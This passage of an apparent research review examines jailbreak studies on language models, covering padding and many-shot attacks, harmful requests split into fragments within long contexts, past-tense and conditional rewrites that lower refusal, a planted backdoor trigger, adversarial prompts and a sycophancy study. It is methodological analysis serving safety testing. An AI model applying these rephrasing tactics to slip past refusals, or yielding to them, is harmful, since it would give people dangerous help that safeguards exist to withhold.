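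These figures may depend heavily on which example is chosen, especially when it is a harmful one. Kim and colleagues list five harmful and five safe examples for the repetition test. A single harmful example gave an average of 32%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, while a single safe example gave an average of 66%, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

### The instruction that stayed in every prompt

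All these comparisons of filler used the same opening instruction, a role-play jailbreak that tells the model its restrictions are off. Kim and colleagues chose it because it showed the three phases most clearly. That is reasonable for studying the phases, but it means the harmless filler always appeared alongside an attack, including when the mock Latin succeeded.

An earlier part of the study can be used to estimate how much this matters. It tested harmful examples with the ordinary instruction, the role-play jailbreak and a blunter jailbreak. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-70B. They come from a separate set of runs, so one differs slightly from the earlier table.

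| Instruction | No examples | 2 examples | 512 examples | Change from none to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 78% | +78 points |
| Role-play jailbreak | 3% | 49% | 88% | +85 points |
| Blunter jailbreak | 87% | 91% | 78% | −9 points |

The effect of the added text depends on the instruction. With the blunter jailbreak, the model already answered most requests, so more text could raise the ASR only slightly. With the ordinary instruction, two examples had no effect, and the ASR was still only 4% with 256. The weak point that Kim and colleagues found at 500 to 1,000 tokens therefore applies to prompts that contain a jailbreak.

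At the maximum length, harmful examples worked without the jailbreak instruction in two models. Under the ordinary instruction they reached 78% in Llama-3.1-70B and 92% in Qwen2.5-7B, but no more than 22% in any of the other four models. Kim and colleagues thus showed that an attack can work with harmless filler and a malicious instruction, or with harmful filler and a harmless instruction. Their comparison of fillers omits harmless filler with a harmless instruction, the only combination that would show length alone defeating refusal.

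### Attacks of nearly equal length

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that content matters. On one model, long irrelevant text had much less effect than long text related to the request.

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, from outside jailbreaking. It attacks systems that read a claim, often with evidence from Wikipedia, and label it true or false. A language model rewrote each claim using persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to authority or vague wording. Because the rewritten claims might be longer, Leite and colleagues told the model to stay within 20% of the original length and then counted the tokens.

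The original claims averaged 17.47 tokens and the persuasive versions 18.91, a difference of 1.44. For comparison, the same model also paraphrased each claim neutrally, which shortened the claims by 2.03 tokens on average. On one of the two datasets, with the correct evidence supplied, the main classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of the original claims, 91.2% of the paraphrases and 76.4% of the persuasive versions. Neutral rewording alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points and persuasive rewording by about 18, with only small average changes in length.

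However, the average hides large differences between techniques. The 20% limit was requested but not enforced. Slogans were on average 8.95 tokens shorter than the originals, or about half their length, while red herrings were 10.35 tokens longer. Seven of the fifteen techniques missed the limit on average. Some were too long and others too short, so these errors largely cancelled out.

Leite and colleagues report this breakdown themselves and use it to make a better argument, that the techniques that added the most length did not do the most damage. Red herrings, which were among those techniques, got a false claim accepted as true only about 1% of the time when the classifier had the evidence. Vague wording, which left the length almost unchanged, did so 38% of the time on one dataset and 15% on the other.

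They conclude that length does not predict the damage. The pattern supports this, but they compare techniques informally and don't fit a model. Their published averages give a correlation of about −0.24 between the number of tokens a technique added and its success with evidence present. With only fifteen techniques, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.31, so a strong tendency for longer rewrites to do more damage is unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

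Some of the loss in accuracy may also come from vague rewriting rather than a weakness in the classifier. An annotator checked a sample of the rewritten claims and found that about 8% had become too vague to verify against the evidence.

The study shows that a change in wording can seriously harm a classifier's performance without a matching change in length. It is unclear how far this applies to jailbreaks. The claims are much shorter than jailbreak prompts, and a result for a difference of ten tokens is not evidence about a difference of a hundred thousand. Labeling a claim correctly is also a different task from refusing a request.

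### Padding changes ability as well as refusal

A model has to do two things for an attack to succeed. It has to not refuse, and it has to produce the harmful help. In symbols:

ASR = P(no refusal) × P(harmful answer | no refusal)

Padding a prompt can change both how often a model refuses and how often its attempts to comply succeed. Suppose long filler cuts a model's refusals from 80% to 40% but also makes its answers worse, so that the share of its attempts that succeed falls from 80% to 20%. The attack success rate (ASR) then falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% to 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. A tester who looked only at the ASR would conclude that padding made the model slightly safer, although it now refuses half as often.

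Something similar happens in agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search or email. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on harmful and benign tasks, adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding where the model's context window allowed. The tools were simulated, and the tasks came with detailed instructions and a hint so that they would be easy without padding. The prompts contained no jailbreak, which makes this a cleaner test of length than most.

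As padding grew, refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens after the task. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80%, and its rate fell with more padding. The size of the drop is uncertain because the abstract reports a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section reports half the starting rate. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths but much more often near the limit of its context window, where Kim and colleagues saw the opposite in two of their models.

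The benign tasks show why fewer refusals need not mean more harm. Grok 4 Fast scored zero on them at 200,000 tokens, so it could no longer complete tasks, whether harmful or benign. GPT-4.1-nano's score on benign tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones fell to about a third. The extra refusals explain only part of the decline.

Some of the refusals may be unrelated to safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that padding can trigger refusals in other ways, and a model that can no longer identify its task may well reply that it cannot help. The team also accessed the models through commercial services whose own filters may have contributed to the refusals.

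Here too, different texts of equal length had different effects, which makes it hard to choose neutral filler. In GPT-4.1-nano, the score on harmful tasks fell least with unrelated fiction, more with articles on the topic, more still with random tokens, and most with a list of other tasks to ignore. Shah and colleagues' result would suggest a different ranking, since unrelated fiction lowered the score less than related articles did. The reason is unclear, because the two studies used different models, tasks and filler, and both measures depend on ability as well as refusal.

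### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

Long prompts can also hide a request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, compared 100 harmful requests in two forms. One form included the request word for word. The other split it into two to four pieces, none of which stated it in full, so the model had to combine them to infer it. Both forms ended with the same neutral question. The pieces appeared alone or among 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books.

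Fu and colleagues counted a response as safe unless a judge gave it the top score for fulfilling the request. These are the average shares of safe responses across 15 models, with the three ways of dividing up a request taken together:

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Implied by fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

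Splitting up the request, with no added text, reduced the share of safe responses by 45 percentage points, far more than adding text did. Adding 64,000 tokens of book text reduced it by 5 points when the request was explicit and by 13 when it was not, and nearly all of that drop had already occurred at 16,000 tokens.

The top row comes close to the combination missing from Kim and colleagues' comparison of fillers, a plain harmful request in harmless text with no jailbreak instruction. Most models hardly changed. More than half of the average decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, whose safe responses fell from 100% to 55%. The match isn't exact, because the models are newer, 64,000 tokens is half of Kim and colleagues' maximum, and the request appeared inside the text instead of at the end as a direct question.

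Some differences were even larger than the averages for the fragments show. When models had to work out a connecting idea before combining the pieces, the share of safe responses from OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b fell from 93% without added text to 37% at 64,000 tokens, while Qwen3-next-80b's rose from 29% to 64%. That rise might equally mean that the model refused better or that it could no longer find the pieces, since an incomplete answer counts as safe.

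Fu and colleagues checked for this by building benign requests in the same way and testing whether the model could reconstruct them. GPT-oss-20b succeeded at least 95% of the time with fragments at every length, while its rate of safe responses to the harmful versions fell. This means that the model was failing to refuse the harmful requests rather than failing to understand them. They report a similar pattern for two other models, but Qwen3-next-80b was not among them.

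The effect of length also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering. With low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 72% of the fragmented requests without added text and 12% at 64,000 tokens, a drop of 60 percentage points. With high effort, the rate fell from 92% to 63%, a drop of 29 points. Because more reasoning cut the drop by about half, the weakness is hard to describe as a property of the prompt's length.

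### Which claims about length survive

Some models will answer harmful requests after a large amount of text that contains nothing harmful, so many-shot attacks do not always need harmful examples. In the clearest cases, which involved models released in 2024, the prompt included a jailbreak instruction and nearly filled the context window.

The broader claim that longer prompts are more dangerous does not hold. Added text made some models refuse more and others refuse less, and several did both at different lengths. Length is also not the main factor in general, because some of the largest differences in Kim and colleagues' data were between different texts of equal length. Evidence that neutral text alone can stop models from refusing a plain request is limited. The average loss in Fu and colleagues' study was 5 points, though one model did much worse.

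Someone testing a new jailbreak can't tell from these results how many points to subtract for length. In the invented example, neutral text accounted for 33 of the 40 points that the story seemed to add. On another model, the same passage might account for none of them, or lower the ASR and make the story look weaker than it is. The length-matched control therefore has to use the same model, instruction and length as the attack. A detector that screens conversations for attacks needs a similar check, since it can learn to treat length itself as a sign of attack. A mismatch of a few tokens matters much less. If an attack is two tokens longer than its baseline and the ASR rises by 40 points, the tester should look first at which words changed.

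## Grammatical form and imperative phrasing

Turning a command into a question changes its length by only a few words, so length can hardly explain a large change in refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reported such a change in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, finding that many models answered harmful requests in the past tense that they had refused in their original form.

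### The past-tense finding

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a past-tense question. To use a harmless example, "Write a bread recipe" might become "How did people bake bread in the 2010s?" They tried 20 rewrites of each request and reported ASR@20, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% with direct requests to 88% with past-tense rewrites. It rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. Allowing 20 attempts contributed to these increases, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the GPT-4o rate was 65% rather than 88%.

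To check whether the past tense was special, they repeated the experiment with the future tense. Averaged over the eight main models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4% for direct requests, 42% for future-tense rewrites and 72% for past-tense ones. The gap between the tenses varied a lot between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 5% in the future tense, while R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks, had an ASR of 94% in the future tense and 98% in the past.

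Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered two possible reasons why the past tense worked better. Safety training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat a question about the past as a harmless question about history. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in text before answering, provided some support for the second explanation. In summaries of their reasoning, the models acknowledged that a request might be harmful but often answered it because it was about the past.

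However, the comparison with direct requests doesn't isolate tense, because the rewriting also turned commands into questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was given three example rewrites, which it was free to depart from but which may have led it to make other changes. All three added a time period, such as a decade, and two made "people" the ones acting. One replaced a request to write a social media post with a question about how people had encouraged a certain behaviour, so it no longer asked for a post.

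The future-tense rewrites were also questions, and they raised the average ASR by 38 points, compared with 68 for the past-tense rewrites. More than half of the effect therefore doesn't require the past tense. The experiment didn't include present-tense questions, which would have shown how much of the effect came from no longer phrasing the request as a command.

A training experiment left the same ambiguity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense rewrites of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. When these refusal examples made up 5% of the training data, the past-tense ASR fell from 74% to 0%, though refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. The training and test rewrites shared the question form as well as the tense, so the model may have learned to refuse based on either one.

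### Eight forms of the same request

Klerings and colleagues tried to separate the two changes, and they interpret the past-tense attack as one case of a wider sensitivity to grammatical form. They used the same 100 harmful requests, all commands, and 100 harmless requests that look harmful and cover related topics. They then had Llama 3.3 70B write seven other versions of each request.

The table lists the eight forms with invented harmless examples. The last column shows how many harmful answers Gemma 2 2B gave, with one response per request. Klerings and colleagues used this small Google model for their internal experiments.

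| Form | Harmless example | Harmful answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Explain how to bake bread. | 0 |
| Declarative | I would like to know how to bake bread. | 2 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it? | 24 |
| Nominalised (nouns replace verbs) | An explanation of the bread-baking process | 21 |
| Present-tense question | How do people bake bread? | 11 |
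| Past-tense question | How did people bake bread? | 17 |
| Future-tense question | How will people bake bread? | 12 |
| Passive question | How is bread baked? | 10 |

The main test covered 16 larger models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model responded to each prompt ten times, and WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful answers, judged the responses. The imperative baseline also had ten tries, so the number of tries can't explain the differences. In a check of 120 responses, the judge disagreed with a human on ten. In nine of those, the judge marked a refusal where the human thought the model had complied, so the reported attack success rates are more likely too low than too high.

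ASR@10 was higher for the worst of seven forms than for the imperative in all 16 models, by between 15 points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). The worst form was the conditional every time. Chance is unlikely to produce that consistency, so the increase is probably not just a result of choosing the worst form after seeing the results. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the increase was greater for the larger model in three families.

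These differences are as large as many of the effects that attack studies attribute to personas or stories. An attack that puts a request into a story may also change it from a command to a question or a hypothetical. If the baseline request remains a command, the reported effect of the story includes the effect of this grammatical change. Phrasing the baseline in the same grammatical form as the attack would remove this confound.

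Testing a present-tense question separates the effect of the question form from the effect of the past tense. On Gemma 2 2B, changing a command to a present-tense question raised the number of harmful answers from 0 to 11, and the past tense added 6 more. In a model that Klerings and colleagues trained, described below, ASR@10 was 0% for commands, 38% for present-tense questions and 58% for past-tense questions. On both models, about two-thirds of the total increase came with the change from command to question. The future tense added only one or two points to the present-tense question, which may be why Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it weaker than the past tense.

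This division is based on two fairly small models, and the 6-point difference on Gemma could be due to chance. The 20-point difference on the other model is less likely to be, so tense probably has some effect of its own.

In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for an internal cause of the past-tense effect. They compared successful and failed past-tense attacks and identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered only in the successful ones. Switching off these heads in four open models lowered the past-tense ASR by 4 to 13 percentage points, from starting values between 28% and 51%. Switching off random heads lowered it by 1 or 2 points.

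Park and colleagues think that models often mistake a past-tense request for a harmless historical question. Their experiment doesn't show this directly. Both the successful and the failed attacks were in the past tense, so comparing them identifies attention heads linked to success, but those heads don't necessarily respond to tense. None of them were among the heads that earlier work had linked to knowledge about time. Turning them off also left most of the attack's success intact.

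### Does the model still detect the harm?

A model that answers a harmful question may not recognise the harm in that form, or may recognise it but fail to refuse. Klerings and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text).

They trained the probe on 70% of the imperative requests. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of a prompt to get one vector, h, and found the average vector for harmful requests, μ(harmful), and for benign ones, μ(benign). A new prompt's score is

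s = cos(h, μ(harmful)) − cos(h, μ(benign))

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The probe averages s over all layers and classifies the prompt as harmful if the result is zero or more.

On the remaining 30% of requests, the probe was about 70% accurate for commands and for each of the other seven forms. The attack success rate varied widely across these forms. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representation of harm persists when the grammar changes, so something else must be weakening refusal.

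An accuracy of 70% is not very high, though, when guessing gives 50%. Each test set contains about 60 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±12 points, so the test could miss a moderate loss of accuracy. Accuracy also depends only on which side of the line each prompt falls, so harmful requests could move closer to the line in conditional form without changing it much.

### From refusal back to grammar

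Klerings and colleagues next looked for internal features that both affect refusal and respond to grammar. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Klerings and colleagues called this distance R and searched earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B for features that raise it.

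Many concepts overlap in the raw activations, so the analysis used sparse autoencoders, which describe the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction in activation space and a short label written by a language model.

If dᵢ is the direction of feature i, its relevance to refusal is

score(i) = dᵢ · ∇R

where ∇R, the gradient, is the direction in which a small change to an earlier layer's activations increases R fastest. A feature with a high score should therefore increase refusal when amplified. Klerings and colleagues averaged the scores over harmful conditional requests that the model had answered. In requests that it already refuses, R is close to its maximum and its gradient is less informative.

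They then compared how strongly each feature responded to imperative and conditional sentences in other text collections, and discarded features that showed no difference. In each of the first five layers, they kept the 50 highest-scoring features that were more active on imperatives. From these they chose by hand those whose labels suggested grammar or phrasing. The feature with the greatest effect was in layer 5 and was labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

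The grammar filter removed only features whose average difference was exactly zero, so even a tiny difference was enough to pass. The imperatives came from television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions, and the conditionals came from another collection, so some features may have passed because they respond to genre.

### Steering the model

A high score predicts that a feature affects refusal. To test this, Klerings and colleagues steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations at every token of the prompt, without changing the prompt's text.

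Gemma had given 97 harmful answers across the seven non-imperative forms. With the imperative feature amplified, it refused in all 97 cases. Only two of these cases involved declaratives, so the result is weak evidence about that form. As a control, Klerings and colleagues amplified three randomly chosen features by the same amount, which turned about 18% of the answers into refusals. Disturbing the activations therefore causes some refusals, but far from all of them.

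This control is not very demanding. Klerings and colleagues selected the imperative feature because it should raise R, and amplified it by the amount that raised R most. The random features had no such advantage. A stricter control would use features with equally high scores but no connection to grammar.

In additional results from Klerings and colleagues, amplifying two features labelled as responding to phrases that begin with "how to" turned 96% and 91% of the harmful answers into refusals. Amplifying a feature for queries and requests for information turned 78% into refusals. These labels come close to describing imperative phrasing, but none is specific to it. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying features labelled with "instructions" or "guidance" turned 97% and 98% into refusals. All these features may respond to someone asking how to do something, which concerns the purpose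 of a request as much as its grammar. The labels are too rough to settle this, and Klerings and colleagues treat them only as a guide.

Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on their grammatical form. The rate for harmful requests was 100%, and Klerings and colleagues take the difference as evidence that refusal depends on grammar and harm together.

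Suppressing the feature had much less effect. Gemma answered 23 of the 100 harmful commands it had previously refused, but only 8 of the answers were harmful. That is about a third of the 24 harmful answers produced by rewriting the same commands as conditionals. Klerings and colleagues used the weakest suppression that lowered R to the level typical of requests the model answers, and a stronger one might have had a larger effect.

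They suggest that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". "Necessary" is too strong, because Gemma refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals and 98 of the declaratives without any steering. The results fit better with the earlier additive account, in which a command form makes refusal more likely but sufficiently clear harm can trigger it in any form.

### Commands in the training data

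Models may associate commands with refusal because they mostly see commands in training, and so learn to recognise harmful requests mainly in that form. Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data of three open model families, Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3, and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up between 59% and 87% of these sentences, depending on the model family and training stage.

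The shares alone don't explain refusal, since most commands in the data are harmless and get an answer. In the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 data, the safety examples were more evenly divided between commands and questions than the other examples. A question in these datasets is therefore more likely than a command to be a safety example, so training on them should not teach a model to refuse commands in particular. Klerings and colleagues argue that the large number of commands in the rest of the data outweighs the more even balance of the safety examples.

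Their retraining experiment is more direct evidence. They trained three versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a tenth of the Tulu 3 instruction data. One had no safety examples, one had safety examples written as commands, and one had safety examples in a mixture of forms. Safety examples made up about 1% of the data in the last two. The table gives ASR@10 for each version.

| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
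|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

The fall from 85% to 8% for conditionals is good evidence that the wording of safety examples affects which requests a model refuses. Scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed, so the model with mixed examples did not become safer by becoming less capable.

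But the ASR for commands rose from 0% to 23%, making them the most successful form against that model. The mixed version had fewer safety examples in the imperative, while the rest of its training data still consisted largely of commands to follow. Klerings and colleagues think this strongly encouraged the model to obey commands, and that a larger training set might weaken the effect. They trained each version only once, so it is hard to know how stable the 23% is.

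The first column complicates their explanation. Without any safety examples, the model already gave harmful answers to 90% of the conditionals and only 38% of the commands. A bias in the safety examples cannot have caused this 52-point gap. The base model may have learned some tendency to refuse blunt commands from its general training text. Some commands may also be harder to fulfil, for instance because they call for finished code, while a general explanation can satisfy a conditional. This experiment doesn't show whether the model was less willing to follow the commands or less able to.

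Safety examples written as commands also lowered the ASR for the four kinds of question, by 27 to 36 points. The ASR for conditionals fell only from 90% to 85%.

Other safety methods have not removed the problem. One such method trains a model to stop and refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Klerings and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B this training reduced the gap between the imperative and the worst form only from 25 to 19 points.

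### Mood or explicitness

Gemma 2 2B refused declaratives about as often as commands, which suggests that the imperative itself did not trigger refusal. It refused 98% of the harmful declaratives and 100% of the harmful commands, and it wrongly refused 30% of the harmless declaratives and 25% of the harmless commands. In the retraining experiment, safety examples written as commands cut the ASR for declaratives from 27% to 5%, and adding examples in other forms did not lower it further.

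A declarative such as "I would like to know how to bake bread" states what the speaker wants as plainly as a command does, but a conditional about what "someone" might do does not. As noted earlier, Klerings and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when the same aims were worded indirectly.

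The way Klerings and colleagues produced their rewrites makes this problem worse. They told the writing model to keep the meaning the same, but the labels for the forms specified more than grammar. The conditional form was labelled "Conditional, Hypothetical" and the nominalised form "Nominalized, Abstract". These were the two most successful forms on Gemma 2 2B, and their hypothetical or abstract wording may have made the harmful purpose less clear. The manual checks covered whether the rewrites were grammatical and had the right form, but did not establish that readers would see the same intent in each version.

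Gemma refused nearly all of the declarative requests, even though they were labeled "Declarative, Indirect". Either the writing model made them fairly explicit despite the label, or indirectness alone isn't enough to avoid refusal. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

To separate mood from explicitness, a tester could write each request as a blunt command, a blunt question, a hedged command and a hedged question, and have people rate how clearly each version conveys the aim. The blunt question should succeed more often than the hedged command if mood matters most, and less often if explicitness does. Until someone runs this test, the safest conclusion is that refusal depends on how a request is phrased, and that commands are one of the phrasings models refuse most reliably.

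### Grammatical templates and subject matter

A model could also associate a sentence pattern with a particular subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but makes no sense.

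To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues built a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact linked two things, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each type of fact had its own template, which stated only that the two things were related, so the wording gave no clue to the subject. They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on these examples, then tested whether the models could complete the facts when the wording changed and when a fact appeared in a template from another subject.

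These are the shares of correct answers for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording of the sentence | Template for the same subject | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms, same template | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, same template | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same template | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

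Moving a fact into another subject's template cut accuracy by more than half. Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference, so the model had not simply memorised strings of words. Antonyms made no difference either, even though they reversed the sentence's meaning. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to rely on the link between template and subject, sometimes at the expense of meaning.

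However, accuracy fell to 13% in the row with random words, where the sentences followed the template exactly, so the sequence of parts of speech is not enough on its own. Accuracy evidently also depended on some of the original words or on the sentence making sense, so the Paris example is not typical of the controlled results. The dataset also ties each subject to a single template far more tightly than ordinary training data would, so it shows that a model can learn such a link but not how often models do.

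Shaib and colleagues then tested models as released, including GPT-4o. With synonyms substituted into the templates, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short texts with 69% accuracy for in-domain templates and 36% for cross-domain ones. But the researchers couldn't see which templates each model had learned with which domain, so they counted a template as in-domain if the model got the item right with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it got the item wrong. A template that fails with its exact wording will often fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason, so a gap like this would appear even if grammar had no effect.

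They tested refusals with 1,000 harmful requests to OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which refused 40% of them in their original form. They then put a phrase before each request that is common in training examples asking for step-by-step reasoning, none of which contain refusals. The refusal rate fell to 2.5%. This would fit their explanation if the phrase's grammar had led the model to treat the request as a reasoning exercise.

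The original words of the phrase seem to matter most, perhaps because the model had seen them many times in training. Synonyms in the same grammatical template lowered the refusal rate only to 35.7%, about the same as a paraphrase with a different structure (34.9%). Random words in the same template lowered it to 21.5%. If the template were responsible for the phrase's effect, the synonyms should have worked nearly as well as the original.

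A template from mathematics problems had mixed effects. When placed before the request, its exact wording raised refusals to 48%, while the version with antonyms lowered them to 19%. When placed after the request, every version raised refusals, to between 49% and 79%. Shaib and colleagues measured refusals here, not harmful answers. Because the added phrase also asks for a task, a model that did that task instead of the harmful request would count as not refusing.

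### Commands and agreement

Commands can also make a model more compliant. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) studied this effect on sycophancy, the tendency of models to move towards whatever opinion the user expresses. They asked six models questions without a settled answer, such as who was in the wrong in a personal conflict or whether video games make children smarter. After each question, they added a sentence that pushed the model towards or away from one answer.

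The sentence could be a statement ("It is certainly the case"), a command ("Consider that it is certainly the case") or a question ("Isn't it certainly the case?"). It could also express low, medium or high certainty. None of these versions added any evidence. Their measure of sycophancy compares how often the model chose the answer under the two kinds of push:

S = log₁₀ [ (P(answer | push towards it) + τ) / (P(answer | push away from it) + τ) ]

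The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the direction of the push made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model chose the answer ten times as often when pushed towards it. On the personal conflicts, with high certainty, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.003 with questions, 0.217 with statements and 0.505 with commands. The last two scores mean it chose the answer about 1.6 and 3.2 times as often when pushed towards it.

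Bhalla and Gligorić call commands the strongest and most consistent trigger, and write that commands were the only form for which the score rose at each level of certainty in all models. Their full results are less uniform. Across the 18 combinations of six models and three datasets, the score rose at both steps in certainty in 12 for commands and 10 for plain statements. At high certainty, commands scored higher than plain statements in 10 of the 18.

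The largest score in the study, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3 with a command, is mostly a product of the formula. A score that high is possible only if the model never chose the answer when pushed away from it, which leaves only τ in the denominator. The low-certainty commands ended in a tag such as "will you?", which the other commands lacked, so some of the rise from low to medium certainty may come from dropping the tag.

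Questions had consistently weaker effects than statements. At high certainty, they scored lower than plain statements in 17 of the 18 series, so this difference is better supported than a special role for commands.

In *Mood Matters*, questions made models less likely to refuse, while here they made models less likely to adopt the user's opinion. The two results are compatible if a question is a weaker signal of what the user wants, since a model then has less reason either to refuse a harmful aim or to adopt an opinion. They also mean that the effect of a command depends on what it asks for, so imperative wording in injected text, where the attacker wants the model to obey, could have the opposite effect from imperative wording in a harmful request.

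## Word order and position

An attack might depend on the order of its words, its position in the prompt, or both. A tester can check these separately by rearranging the words while leaving the attack in place, and by moving the attack while keeping its wording the same.

If the meaning view is right, an attack should fail when its words are scrambled, unless single words carry its message. Position can be a confound in any attack that adds text. For example, placing a story before a request changes the prompt's content and also moves the request to the end.

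### Scrambling tokens and scrambling words

Scrambling keeps a text's length and its words or tokens, but removes their order. The result can depend on which unit the tester shuffles. Suppose a model splits "unhappy gardener" into the tokens "un", "happy", "gard" and "ener". Shuffling the words can only give "gardener unhappy", which a reader can still roughly understand. Shuffling the tokens might give "ener un gard happy", which contains neither of the original words. If an attack fails after its tokens are scrambled, it may have failed because the words were broken up rather than because their order was lost.

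This distinction matters in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), which studies Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during training. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French. A planted trigger like this is called a backdoor. Unlike a jailbreak, it involves no harmful request or refusal, but it has the advantage that researchers know exactly which text causes the effect.

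The three-word trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order. Four of the five other orders worked between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time, but the complete reversal worked only 69.8% of the time.

Scrambling the tokens gave a very different result. A random shuffle almost always breaks up the trigger's three words, because only six of the 362,880 possible orders of its nine different tokens, three per word, keep every word intact. Kulumba and colleagues measured how much each of the 128 attention heads in four early layers contributed to the switch to French. When the trigger was intact, about ten heads contributed to assembling it. When its tokens were scrambled, the contribution of every head was close to zero.

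Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first builds each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then adds the three words together, where order mostly doesn't matter. They suggest that the full reversal may put the words in positions that later heads don't normally attend to.

Testers would have concluded that the trigger depends on its exact sequence if they had scrambled only its tokens, but that order hardly matters if they had shuffled only its words. The two tests should agree more often for a jailbreak in everyday English, because common words are usually single tokens. The trigger is also an easy case for reordering because it has only three words and no argument, so there is little grammar to disrupt.

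### Machine-generated prompts

Some attacks come from a program that searches for tokens that push a model towards a chosen output. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish, which raises the question of whether the order of the tokens matters.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examined 208 machine-generated, ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model without safety training. Each prompt made the model produce exactly the same continuation as a Wikipedia passage did. The continuations were ordinary sentences, so the prompts were not jailbreaks, but the search method was a variant of one that attackers use.

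The team first deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and these lost 2.6 on average. The deleted tokens almost never included the last one. The team then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Many tokens were filler with hundreds of possible substitutes, while half had 15 or fewer. Replacing the last token nearly always ruined the output.

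An autoregressive language model predicts the next token from the last position in the prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that, although the rest of an adversarial prompt looked like gibberish, the pair formed by its last token and the continuation's first token was typically about as common in ordinary text as the pairs in natural sentences.

Shuffling results are hard to interpret because shuffling a ten-token prompt usually moves the last token. The prompt may then fail even if the order of the other nine tokens doesn't matter. A tester could separate the two effects by shuffling everything except the last token. Rakotonirina and colleagues report that earlier shuffling experiments disagree. One found that machine-generated prompts are more sensitive to rearrangement than natural ones. Another found that the prompts that transfer best to other models are less sensitive than the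 rest. A third got different results for different model families.

The last token may also matter less in a chatbot, where software normally adds markers between the user's text and the model's reply, so an attack string at the end of the user's message is near, but not at, the end of the full prompt.

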